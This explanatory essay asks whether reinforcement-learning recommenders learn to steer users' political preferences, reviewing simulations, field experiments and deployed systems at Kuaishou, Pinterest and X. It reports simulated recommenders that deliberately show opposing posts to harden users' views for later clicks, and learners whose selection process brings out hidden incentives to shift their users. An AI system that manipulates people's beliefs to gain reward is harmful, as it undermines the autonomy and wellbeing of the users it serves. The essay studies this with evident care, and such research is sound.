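The second phase is hard to explain except as a way to change the user. If posts could not affect users, a system that had already identified a left-winger would gain nothing by spending a quarter of the session on posts that she clicks 10% of the time. The same three phases appeared when the researchers tested the system on four new types of user, including users more extreme than any in training and partisans who disliked centrist posts.

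In the political simulation, the system made left-wing users more attached to left-wing posts and right-wing users more attached to right-wing posts, while centrists stayed where they were. It did not gather everyone in one place, unlike the system on the circle. Both simulations reward engagement over a long horizon, but they differ in how users can change. On the circle, any user can eventually reach the most profitable preference, while in the political simulation a left-winger can never become a right-winger.

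### A simple rule did about as well

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a crude recommender for comparison. It showed posts at random for the first ten steps, then always showed posts from the source with the highest click rate so far. It was not designed to change users' preferences, but it earned a similar total reward.

They consider this a reason for more concern, because the learning algorithm arrived at the manipulative strategy each time they retrained it, even though a simpler rule that avoids deliberate manipulation would have performed nearly as well. A company could also read the result as good news, since it would lose little by using the simpler rule. The comparison is imperfect, however. Ten random posts include about three from the opposing side on average, so the simpler rule also hardens users' views a little by accident and then gets the extra clicks.

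The researchers chose basic Q-learning because, in a problem this small, it is guaranteed to approach the best policy if it trains for long enough. Large recommenders need deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and has no such guarantee. It might settle on a decent policy that doesn't shift users' opinions, even where another policy would earn a higher reward. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, more sources (including non-political ones), and users whose opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

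### Does opposing content harden people's views?

The strategy depends on the assumption that right-wing posts make left-wing users more left-wing, and that left-wing posts make right-wing users more right-wing. Psychologists call this a backfire or boomerang effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this assumption from a Twitter field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018).

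The experiment recruited Democrats and Republicans in the United States who used Twitter at least three times a week. Some were offered $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Before and after, participants answered ten policy questions, which placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

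Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for the 53 who could answer every weekly question about the account's tweets. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift among Republicans, which might have come from seeing more politics of any kind or from irritation with elites. People who were not being paid might have ignored the messages.

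The simulation differs from this evidence in three ways. It applies the effect equally to both sides, although the experiment found it only among Republicans. The effect is also much faster in the simulation. The Twitter accounts sent about 720 messages in a month and produced an average shift of 0.12 points, while the simulated recommender hardens a user with seven or eight posts. Finally, the experiment measured opinions about policy, whereas the simulated recommender is rewarded for clicks. Someone who becomes slightly more conservative on immigration will not necessarily click on more conservative posts.

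Later research casts doubt on the backfire effect. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, designed an experiment in which backfire should appear if it is common. They asked liberals to read articles on strongly conservative sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read strongly left-wing ones such as Mother Jones, every other day for twelve days. About a third of the 958 participants were in a control group. The readers' views did not become more extreme on any of the five issues tested, even among people with strong political identities. The readers also did not come to dislike the opposing party's supporters more. Some hostility towards people with different views on particular issues increased slightly, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number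 of comparisons.

Six articles are much less exposure than a month of tweets, as Casas and colleagues acknowledge, so the results of both experiments could be correct. But other studies they review also found no backfire effect. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments on contentious issues and concluded that such effects are the exception. Levy randomly assigned Facebook users to subscribe to liberal or conservative outlets. News from the opposing side left their policy views unchanged and reduced their dislike of political opponents. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also cites a Facebook result of this kind as contrary to the Twitter finding. The backfire effect may exist for some people and some kinds of message, but a recommender could not rely on it as the simulation allows.

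If opposing posts did not make users more partisan, the second phase of the learned strategy would only lose clicks, and training would remove it. Posts from users' own side might still make them more partisan, but that would be the by-product that reallyeli described, not a learned strategy.

### Rewarding the system for shifting beliefs

In some models, simulated users move towards views close to their own and away from distant ones. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) uses such a model to ask whether someone could deliberately build a recommender that changes political beliefs.

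In this model, each user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and most start in one of two clusters around −0.5 and 0.3. Each item has a position on the same scale. If d is the item's position minus the user's belief, the belief shifts in proportion to

d(1 − d²).

When a user at 0.3 sees a centrist item at 0, d (the item's position minus the user's) is −0.3. The formula gives a shift of −0.27, so the user moves left, towards the item. If the same user sees a far-left item at −0.9, d is −1.2 and the shift is +0.53, so the user moves right, away from the item. This backfire happens only when the item is more than half the scale away from the user. Other factors weaken the shift for users near the ends of the scale and strengthen it for users who have clicked a lot, on the assumption that they have come to trust the platform. Users who see too many items they don't like may leave.

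Sparr trained three recommenders with a form of deep Q-learning and tested each on 1,000 simulated users. One earned a point for any click. A polarising system earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right items, and a depolarising system earned them only for clicks on items near the centre. The polarising system moved most users to the far left or far right. It often began with mildly partisan items, which built up the user's trust, and showed extreme ones later. About half of the users who started in the centre quit the platform. The depolarising system drew users to positions near the centre, between about −0.25 and 0.25.

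By contrast, the system that earned a point for any click changed beliefs only a little on average, and it did not recommend extreme content, even to users at the extremes. By the end, no far-right users remained and there were fewer extreme views overall. But users had gathered more tightly around two peaks, near −0.5 and 0.25, close to where the original clusters had been. The average distance between users grew, which Sparr notes could be called an increase in polarisation. The tighter clustering also fits the earlier definition of concentration, with two regions instead of one.

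This system had the same horizon and the same means of influence as the other two. It probably moved users less because clicks in its simulation depend only on the distance between the user and the item. A centrist who sees centrist items clicks as often as a partisan who sees partisan ones. Moving a user therefore brings no lasting gain, as in the worked example when h is no greater than m. On the circle, by contrast, users at 270° yielded more reward than users elsewhere, and in the three-source simulation a hardened partisan clicked more than an ordinary one.

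The thesis also gives a rough estimate of how much engagement a platform would lose by deliberately manipulating users. Users clicked 60% of the items from the system that sought any click, 59% from the polarising one and 51% from the depolarising one. The share of users who left was 15%, 18% and 23% respectively. Sparr treats the losses as a strong argument against deploying such systems. But the polarising system's click rate was only one percentage point lower, so in this model a platform's owner who wanted to polarise users for other reasons could have done so with almost no loss of engagement. Depolarising users reduced engagement more, perhaps because the system could not use backfire to push people towards the centre.

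As Sparr acknowledges, this simulation also contains no real user data, and its numbers are not estimates for any platform.

### Learned users and language-model users

Learning from data how users change reduces the reliance on handwritten rules. Carroll and colleagues tried this with a transformer, the kind of neural network used in modern language models, which they trained on 7,500 recorded runs of ten steps each. The recordings contained only what the recommender had shown and what the users had picked. They then trained a long-horizon recommender on the transformer's predictions and tested it on the original simulated users.

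The new recommender got less engagement than the one trained directly on the users, 6.40 compared with 7.49. It also had a worse total when judged by the users' initial preferences, −1.24 compared with −0.08. A company with ordinary records of what users saw and chose might therefore be able to train such a system without knowing how its users' preferences work and without experimenting on them during training. These results are not independent evidence that the effect occurs in people, because the records came from simulated users with the two built-in peaks, and the network had learned to imitate those users.

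Language models could simulate users without an explicit formula for their behavior. The model receives a description of a person, reads the posts in that person's feed, and produces a reaction. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) belongs to this line of research and surveys earlier projects, which compare recommendation algorithms, test possible platform changes, and let the connections between simulated users evolve. These projects examine how opinions develop under various feeds, which is half of the experiment needed here.

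Recommenders that learn from simulated users by reinforcement learning also exist. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes simulators in which language models stand in for users and generate training data for recommenders, including news recommenders that train without real readers. Developers build these simulators to improve recommendations, so they mainly care whether the simulated clicks are realistic. Researchers have also used some simulation frameworks to look for filter bubbles, in which users see an ever narrower range of content, but *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) calls these efforts "limited in depth".

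None of these three papers reproduces the effect. A direct test would train a long-horizon recommender, a myopic one and a random one on the same language-model users, and compare where the users' opinions ended up. It would also need evidence that the simulated users change their minds as people do. According to *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, studies suggest that language models can reproduce some patterns in human survey responses. But matching people's current beliefs is easier than matching how they would respond to a month of posts. Researchers could test how well simulated users match those responses by repeating an experiment with a known result, such as the Twitter study, and checking whether simulated Republicans and Democrats respond as the real ones did.

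## Can users be concentrated without reinforcement learning?

In the simulation on the circle, even the myopic recommender, which did not plan ahead, pushed users some way towards the most profitable preference. Simpler systems can have similar effects through a feedback loop. The system shows a user more of what she clicked before, which may strengthen her interest, and then learns from her clicks on items that it chose itself. None of this requires reinforcement learning or a reward for future clicks.

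### Six rounds of a feedback loop

Suppose a user clicks 50% of the political items she sees and 40% of the cooking items. A simple recommender shows her 100 items per round, starting with 50 of each, and divides each later round in proportion to the clicks each topic received in the previous one. The first round produces 25 clicks on politics and 20 on cooking, so politics gets 25/45, or 56%, of the second round.

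The table shows invented numbers for two versions of this user. In one, her interests never change. In the other, exposure reinforces them. Whenever a topic fills more than half of a round, her click rate for it rises by two percentage points and her click rate for the other topic falls by two.

| Round | Politics in feed, fixed interests | Politics in feed, reinforced interests | Reinforced click rates (politics, cooking) |
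|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50%, 40% |
| 2 | 56% | 56% | 50%, 40% |
| 3 | 61% | 61% | 52%, 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 68% | 54%, 36% |
| 5 | 71% | 76% | 56%, 34% |
| 6 | 75% | 84% | 58%, 32% |

The feed narrows even if the user does not change, because the recommender counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. Dividing clicks by items shown would recover the true rates of 50% and 40%. But a system that always showed the topic with the higher rate would then stop showing cooking.

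With reinforcement, the click rates change, and total clicks rise from 45 in the first round to about 54 in the sixth. The recommender gains clicks by changing the user, even though its calculations never include that gain.

### Similar behaviour, unchanged preferences

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studied the version with fixed interests on a larger scale. The researchers simulated communities of 100 users who each picked one item at every step, based on their own tastes and the item's place in the list. They tested four common kinds of recommender, including one that ranked items by overall popularity and one that used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items from past behaviour. For comparison, they also ran a random recommender and an ideal one with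 perfect information about how much each user would like each item.

They measured how similar two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. If two people each read ten articles and have five in common, their score is 5/15. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

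When the systems trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When the systems retrained at every step on behaviour they had influenced, all four pushed the overlap between users above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in how much users liked what they consumed. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most of all under the popularity ranking.

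Only the simulated users' behaviour became concentrated. Their preferences were as varied at the end as at the beginning. Similarly, a million people may read the same three political sites because a feed puts those sites first, without coming to share an opinion.

### When exposure changes the interest

For preferences to move, exposure has to affect what people want. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when repeated exposure would carry a user's interest in an item arbitrarily far from its starting level, which they call degeneracy. In their simplest model, interest is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and each exposure changes it to

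(1 + k)μ + b.

The constant b shifts interest by the same amount at each exposure, and k determines whether existing interest reinforces itself. With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten exposures, and a dislike of −1 deepens to about −2.6. With k = −0.1 instead, the interest of 1 shrinks to about 0.35, as it might for a user who is getting bored. If k is positive, interest grows without limit in the positive or negative direction, unless it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point.

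Jiang and colleagues also prove a version with random steps. Roughly, interest is certain to stray arbitrarily far if each exposure has a chance of raising it when it is above some level and of lowering it when it is below that level. It never comes back if the steps also have a maximum size and, far enough out, the average step moves interest outwards by at least a fixed amount.

Under such conditions, the recommender affects only how quickly degeneracy occurs. Even random recommendations eventually produce it if the item keeps coming back. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every system except the random one soon narrowed the user's top interests to the five items that exposure reinforced most.

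More exploration, meaning more recommendations made partly at random to learn about the user, usually slowed concentration. But adding a little randomness to a system that knew the user's interests perfectly sped it up, because the randomness uncovered items in which her interest could grow faster. The most effective protection was to combine exploration with a catalogue that kept growing, so that no single item had to return indefinitely. The daily supply of new political articles may not provide this protection, because an "item" in this model can also be a category, such as right-wing commentary, which can keep returning even if every article is new.

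The theory covers one user at a time and treats items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, in which one person's clicks help determine what another person sees. The theory also does not establish whether different users end up with the same preferences.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, address that question with a model in which preferences and items are both directions in a space. A user who sees an item moves towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it, and stronger feelings produce larger moves. If p is her preference, q the item and η her sensitivity, her new preference is

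p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1. When a system keeps showing the same item, each exposure divides the tangent of the angle between user and item by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60° away is about 34° away after ten exposures and 6° away after thirty.

A system that gives each user the item closest to their preferences draws users with the same closest item to the same point, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. With five items, the preferences of a thousand users can end up at five points. If most items lie in one region, most users may end up there too, while a more varied catalogue lets them stay closer to where they began.

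In this model, a long-horizon system would gain little by choosing where the user's preferences end up. Any item that the user likes even slightly becomes a near-perfect match if the system keeps showing it, so no endpoint yields much more reward than another.

Users' preferences can also become concentrated without personalisation. In earlier work that Dean and Morgenstern build on, everyone sees the same content and the population still ends up at two opposite poles. But that result depends on people's preferences moving away from content they dislike, and the experiments on backfire give little support for this in politics.

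### Rewarding likes and shares

A more recent model shows how a popularity ranking can favour extreme news without any change in tastes. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, make four assumptions:

- People click more on items near the top of a list.
- They prefer news that matches their own views.
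- People with more extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read.
- The ranking moves items up as they attract clicks.

Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η. (This η is unrelated to the sensitivity in the previous model.) Personalisation gives left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users separate rankings. A parameter λ sets how much clicks from outside a group count towards its ranking, from fully at λ = 0 to not at all at λ = 1.

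The researchers first tested the assumptions about behaviour on 432 people in the United States, who chose articles from randomly ordered lists of ten. Moving up one place made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, other things being equal. Participants on the far left and far right said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for other participants.

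With η = 100, a click from someone who shares half of what they open adds 51 points on average (1 + 0.5 × 100), while a click from someone who shares 35% adds 36. The more extreme reader therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence on what the next person sees.

In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, the rankings changed after each participant. One version used a single ranking for everyone and ignored likes and shares. The other fully personalised the rankings and set η = 100. In the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme news from their own side than in the first, and about 15–20% less on centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Extreme right-wing articles had an average position of 3.2 in the rankings shown to right-leaning participants, compared with 7.7 in the shared ranking.

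In the model, a left-leaning user's taste for each kind of article stays fixed, so the feedback loop works only by changing the order of the list. This moves what the two sides read further apart. The experiment measured clicks, not attitudes, and it changed personalisation and the reward for sharing at the same time. The researchers' simulations suggest that personalisation contributed more to polarisation than the reward did.

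### How a myopic learner can come to change its users

The loops described so far give the system no incentive to change its users in one way rather than another. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't always prevent such an incentive, even though a myopic learner's objective excludes later clicks.

Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what users want or by changing who uses the service. If a feed of angry political posts drives moderates away, the remaining users are more alike and easier to predict, even though nobody has changed their mind. An analyst who looked only at active users would see preferences become more concentrated.

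An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve the system's performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it. They built two small "unit tests" to check whether a training method keeps the incentive hidden. One is a prediction task in which a deliberately wrong guess now makes a later target easier to predict. The other adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, so that an agent plays against its own previous move.

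| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should defect. Cooperating is like showing the partisan item in the earlier worked example.

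Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. Their main method, population-based training, runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still had γ = 0, but those that happened to cooperate more were in a better situation when the outer process compared scores, so it copied them. When populations were large and compared often, they ended up cooperating much of the time.

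A company makes a crude selection of the same kind when it tests several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. The experiments don't show that this selection would be strong enough to matter in practice, because they used far more rounds of selection on a far simpler problem.

Cooperation can persist without an outer process. A Q-learning agent with γ = 0 mostly repeats its previous move, so its records of cooperating come mainly from steps that followed cooperation, when rewards are higher. Cooperation can then appear as rewarding as defection. Cooperation persisted in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.

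Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender for ten types of user. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visitors typically belonged to a single type. The researchers designed the simulation so that users' interests and the mix of visitors could shift, so the finding is that population-based training increased these shifts.

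To prevent this, they tried context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its situation, the next learner gets the benefit. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the unit tests but had little effect on the shifts in the news simulation. The researchers think the method is poorly suited to that setting because the copies become different over time, and so does the best behaviour in each.

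### Why the loop may not concentrate a population

Large changes in individuals can leave the population looking much the same. In a model by Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion (weight α), her current opinion (weight β) and the recommended item (the remainder). If the system settles on one item, picked at random, and never tries another, her opinion approaches

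w × initial opinion + (1 − w) × item, where w = α/(1 − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, w is 1/3. A user at 3 who keeps seeing items at −3 ends up at −1, and a user at −3 who keeps seeing items at 3 ends up at 1. Both have crossed the middle, but their average is still 0.

Now suppose users' initial opinions and the items both follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. As w approaches 0, users adopt the positions of their items. The population keeps its original spread, but the typical user moves 2.8 points (root mean square). Repeated polls of different people would not detect this movement, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

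The cancellation is complete only at that limit. With w = 1/3, the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.5, so opinions become somewhat more concentrated. The result also depends on items having the same spread as opinions. In a simulation where most items lay to one side of the users, Lanzetti and colleagues found that the whole population shifted towards the items.

Users may also resist by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model a user who divides her chance of clicking by a fixed number whenever her opinion is too far from her initial one. If the number is two, a chance of 80% falls to 40% and then 20%. As long as the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far from her initial opinion, her chance of clicking approaches zero, and the feed can then affect her only through friends who keep clicking. The strategy requires her to notice that her opinion has changed, and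 the model assumes that her initial opinion keeps pulling her back.

Boredom has a similar effect without deliberate effort. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which corresponds to a negative k in the model by Jiang and colleagues. A recommender that responds to falling clicks would then have to recommend more varied items.

Exploration can also reveal interests that the loop had left out. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Among users in the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

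According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users so little celebrity content that it had few clicks from which to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied more clicks, and the system continued to recommend related videos afterwards. This is evidence from real users that a temporary change in exposure can have a lasting effect on a recommender.

On this account, the recommender learned a preference users already had. The videos might also have created some of the new interest, and higher engagement alone can't rule that out. Luo and colleagues argue that differences between users and between types of content help distinguish learning by the recommender from persuasion or novelty.

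### Telling amplification from steering

The same difficulty arises when a platform shows someone increasingly extreme political videos, which has four possible explanations. Each video may have been the one most likely to get a click at that step. The videos may have strengthened a leaning the person already had. The person's clicks may have revealed a taste that the system had missed. Or training may have favoured the sequence because it produces users who click more later. Only the last is steering, the strategy Russell describes. Evidence that engagement-based ranking promotes extreme content would fit all four.

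The best way to distinguish steering from amplification is to compare users who start in different places. Suppose four users are at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and users around 4 are the most profitable because the site has the most material for them. Amplification pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, perhaps to −4, −3, 3 and 4. Steering brings all four close to 4, if the left-leaning users can move that far within the system's horizon. The two right-leaning users move right in both cases, so only the left-leaning users show which effect is present.

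| Situation | Amplification | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| User leans towards the most profitable region | Moves further towards it | Moves further towards it |
| User leans away from it | Moves further away | Moves towards it, if the horizon is long enough |
| Both ends are equally profitable | Moves to the nearer end | Usually moves to the nearer end |
| An item loses clicks now but makes the user click more later | Appears only through error or exploration | Appears whenever the later clicks outweigh the loss |

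Users' final positions are therefore often not enough to tell whether a system steered them or amplified their existing preferences. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the final positions were consistent with amplification, and only the earlier run of opposing posts suggested steering.

Two of the simulated recommenders in Jiang and colleagues' study differ in the same way. The "Oracle" shows what a user likes most now, while the "Optimal Oracle" shows the items in which her interest will grow fastest, which maximises long-run engagement. Suppose a user's interest is 0.9 in cooking, where it grows slowly, and 0.1 in politics, where it grows quickly. Under the simulation's rule for clicks, she would click a cooking item with probability 0.71 and a political one with probability 0.52. The Oracle starts with cooking. The Optimal Oracle starts with politics, which lowers the expected clicks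 on the first item by about 0.19. If exploration later raises her interest in politics above her interest in cooking, both systems will show politics, and it will no longer be possible to tell from her feed which one she has.

The test that reallyeli proposed therefore works best early on, before the two feeds converge. Exploration also loses clicks at that stage, but this loss should fade as the system learns about a user, and exploration is not directed towards items that change people. Researchers with access to a platform could also compare two versions of a recommender that differ only in γ. If the version with the higher γ gave up more immediate clicks, that would show that later engagement affects which items it selects. It would not by itself show that users' preferences had changed, since a long-horizon system may show less clickbait just to keep users' trust.

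The comparison also needs a version that is really myopic. Krueger and colleagues found that γ = 0 does not guarantee this if an outer process keeps whichever version performs best over a longer period.

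## Do real platforms train their recommenders this way?

Some platforms use reinforcement learning in their feeds, usually for one decision inside a larger system. The most detailed accounts cited here come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. According to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on how Kuaishou orders its main feed, the app has more than 400 million daily users, who average over two hours a day on it. The rewards in these accounts include watch time, follows, gifts and saves, and the companies judge success largely by time spent and return visits.

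### From YouTube and Facebook to Kuaishou

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, a paper from Kuaishou (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), lists some of the earlier work on reinforcement learning. Facebook released Horizon, an open-source platform for applying reinforcement learning, in 2018. In 2019, Google researchers published a YouTube recommender that used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely if high rewards follow it. Its training had to correct for the fact that an older system had chosen the recommendations in the logs it learned from.

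SlateQ, also from 2019, calculates the value of a list from the values of its items, under some assumptions. This avoids having to evaluate every possible list separately, since there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill ten places from 1,000 videos. Choosing whole lists is still hard on a platform with millions of items, so some later systems score items with ordinary prediction and use reinforcement learning only to adjust the scores.

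### Which authors to promote

The system that Li, Gao and colleagues built is of this kind. For each user and author, it chooses a number a, and the final score of the author's item becomes

score × (c + aw)ᵇ,

where c, w and b are constants. If all three are 1, choosing a = 0.5 raises the item's score by half.

The state describes the user, the author and their history, including how long the user has watched the author and how many gifts the user has sent. Gifts are virtual presents that viewers send to live-streamers, and they bring in revenue. A click, an effective view, a follow and a gift each earn one point, and separate networks estimate the long-run total for each. One step lasts until the same user next interacts with the same author. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is ten such interactions, which could take weeks or months.

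The system learns from recent logs. Kuaishou could match two consecutive interactions with the same author in only 47% of cases, so a second model predicts the next state when it is missing. The live system sometimes takes an action other than the one it rates highest.

Kuaishou tested the system on over 20 million users of the live-stream feed in Kwai, another of its apps, from July to October 2024. Revenue rose by 38.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. In a later test on Kuaishou's video feed, watch time rose by only 0.13% and weekly retention by 0.02%.

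The researchers want to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" of users and authors. A user who clicks on a streamer, then follows her and then pays her has become more attached to her, and the system receives a reward at each stage. If the streamer is a political commentator, the reward is the same whether the user already agreed with her or came to share her views.

Before the live tests, the researchers ran the system on simulated users based on Kuaishou's data. With an ordinary ranking model, users clicked on 59% of items and made about two requests per session. With the reinforcement learning system, they clicked on 50% but made about 13 requests and watched more than six times as much. A long-horizon system should trade immediate clicks for later engagement in this way. The simulated users could quit at any point, so the system may have gained by keeping them from leaving, and the result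 doesn't show that their tastes changed. The reinforcement learning system's recommendations were also much more varied than the ranking model's.

### Which page to open

*KLAN* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different decision at Kuaishou, namely which page a user sees when he opens the app. The options include a personalised page and an "Explore" page with more varied videos. The state includes what the user has watched that day and how often he has opened the app, and the reward is the time he spends before leaving.

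Kuaishou trains this part on hourly logs with conservative Q-learning, a variant of the algorithm in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Ordinary Q-learning can overrate actions that rarely appear in the logs, so the conservative variant lowers its estimates for them. A second model, trained on data from a randomised trial without reinforcement learning, estimates which pages each user prefers from day to day. A third sets the weight given to each of the other two.

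The combined system now serves all of Kuaishou's users. In a 60-day test, it raised the number of daily users by 0.205%, or about 820,000 people if the app has 400 million daily users. More users also began to use several pages instead of one, which was one of the researchers' aims. The reinforcement learning part alone raised time in the app by 0.067%, less than the 0.159% from the model of stable preferences and the 0.316% from the whole system.

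### Long-term rewards without reinforcement learning

Pinterest uses ordinary prediction to try to improve retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* explains that return visits are rare, delayed and hard to attribute to a particular recommendation. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people come back.

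They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change. Light browsing across many categories predicted the opposite, after the researchers controlled for how much each user had seen.

Pinterest turned these findings into three kinds of reward. The first is a discounted sum of actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots during the rest of the session. The second penalises items that people open and abandon within a second, or half a second for less regular users. The third rewards engagement with items unlike any of the user's known interests. The ranking model learns to predict the first two rewards and adds these predictions to a weighted sum that also includes predicted clicks and saves.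 Pinterest implements the third by giving such items double weight in training.

| | Kuaishou, promoting authors | Kuaishou, choosing a page | Pinterest, deeper sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, combined with other models | Supervised prediction |
| Reward | Clicks, views, follows, gifts | Time in the app per visit | Saves, downloads, screenshots |
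| How far ahead | About ten interactions with one author (γ = 0.9) | Later visits, mainly the same day | Rest of the session |
| Learns from | Fresh logs, with some random exploration | Hourly logs | Logged sessions |
| Reported gain | Weekly retention +0.021% | Daily users +0.205% (whole system) | Weekly users +0.1% |

A company may consider longer-term outcomes even when its model has a short horizon. Pinterest tunes the weights outside its ranking model, choosing values that improve retention and keep immediate engagement steady, and it tests changes to its home feed for three to four weeks. This is a mild, documented form of the outer selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

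Kuaishou has also improved retention with supervised learning. In *SWIM*, one model proposes about 70 lists, and another, trained on the results of whole sessions, picks the best. Over seven days, the method raised time in the app by 0.351% and retention by 0.048%. That retention gain is more than twice the one from the system that promotes authors, though the comparison is rough because the tests differed.

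### Recommenders that generate their answers

Newer recommenders generate a list of items much as a language model generates words, and they are also trained with reinforcement learning. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model for Kuaishou's main feeds, tuned with reinforcement learning to match user preferences. The model performed about as well as the existing multi-stage system. When a reward model also selected among its outputs, users spent 0.54% more time in the main app and 1.24% more in a lighter version.

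Its successor learns from users' feedback. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports increases of 9.6% to 29.2% in likes, follows, comments and forwards. But views of "cold-start" videos (new ones with little history) fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the lighter one. The researchers also report higher "cluster density", which presumably means the recommended videos were more alike. They describe both as concerns for the platform as a whole. These results show concentration in what people see, but people's preferences may be as varied as before.

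Work on retention also extends to search. *SaFRO* (2026) uses policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, to combine several signals into a ranking for Kuaishou's video search. Its offline tests include a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day.

### X's published formula

By contrast, much of the ranking code for X's For You feed is public. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release of the current system to 20 January. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that X added the working weights on 13 August. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities of likes, replies and other actions, as in the earlier example with invented numbers.

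A like had a weight of 0.5 in August, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, according to The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026). X has changed the weights several times since. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outside user's reading of a release from after 24 November 2026, gives 0.708 for a like, 20 for a reply between people who follow each other, and −55.72 for marking a post "not interested". With those weights, a 20% chance of a like adds 0.142 to a post's score, and a 0.25% chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.139.

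X has also begun to label posts that push people to reply. According to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was active because one switch is missing from the public code.

These weights all apply to responses to the post being ranked. None of these accounts mentions a discount factor, a reward for coming back next week or a prediction of how the user might change. The formula they describe is therefore myopic, although it includes follows, which had a weight of 4 in August and mostly affect what the user sees later.

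X could still optimize over a longer horizon through its choice of weights. It changed the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the latest release, with three other values in between. The published formula does not show how X chose these values. If X compares versions by how many users remain active after several weeks, it selects for long-term effects as Pinterest does.

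### Could these systems learn to change their users?

To steer opinions deliberately, a system needs a horizon long enough for opinions to change, a signal that tracks the change, and enough exploration to find what causes it. The deployed systems only partly meet these conditions.

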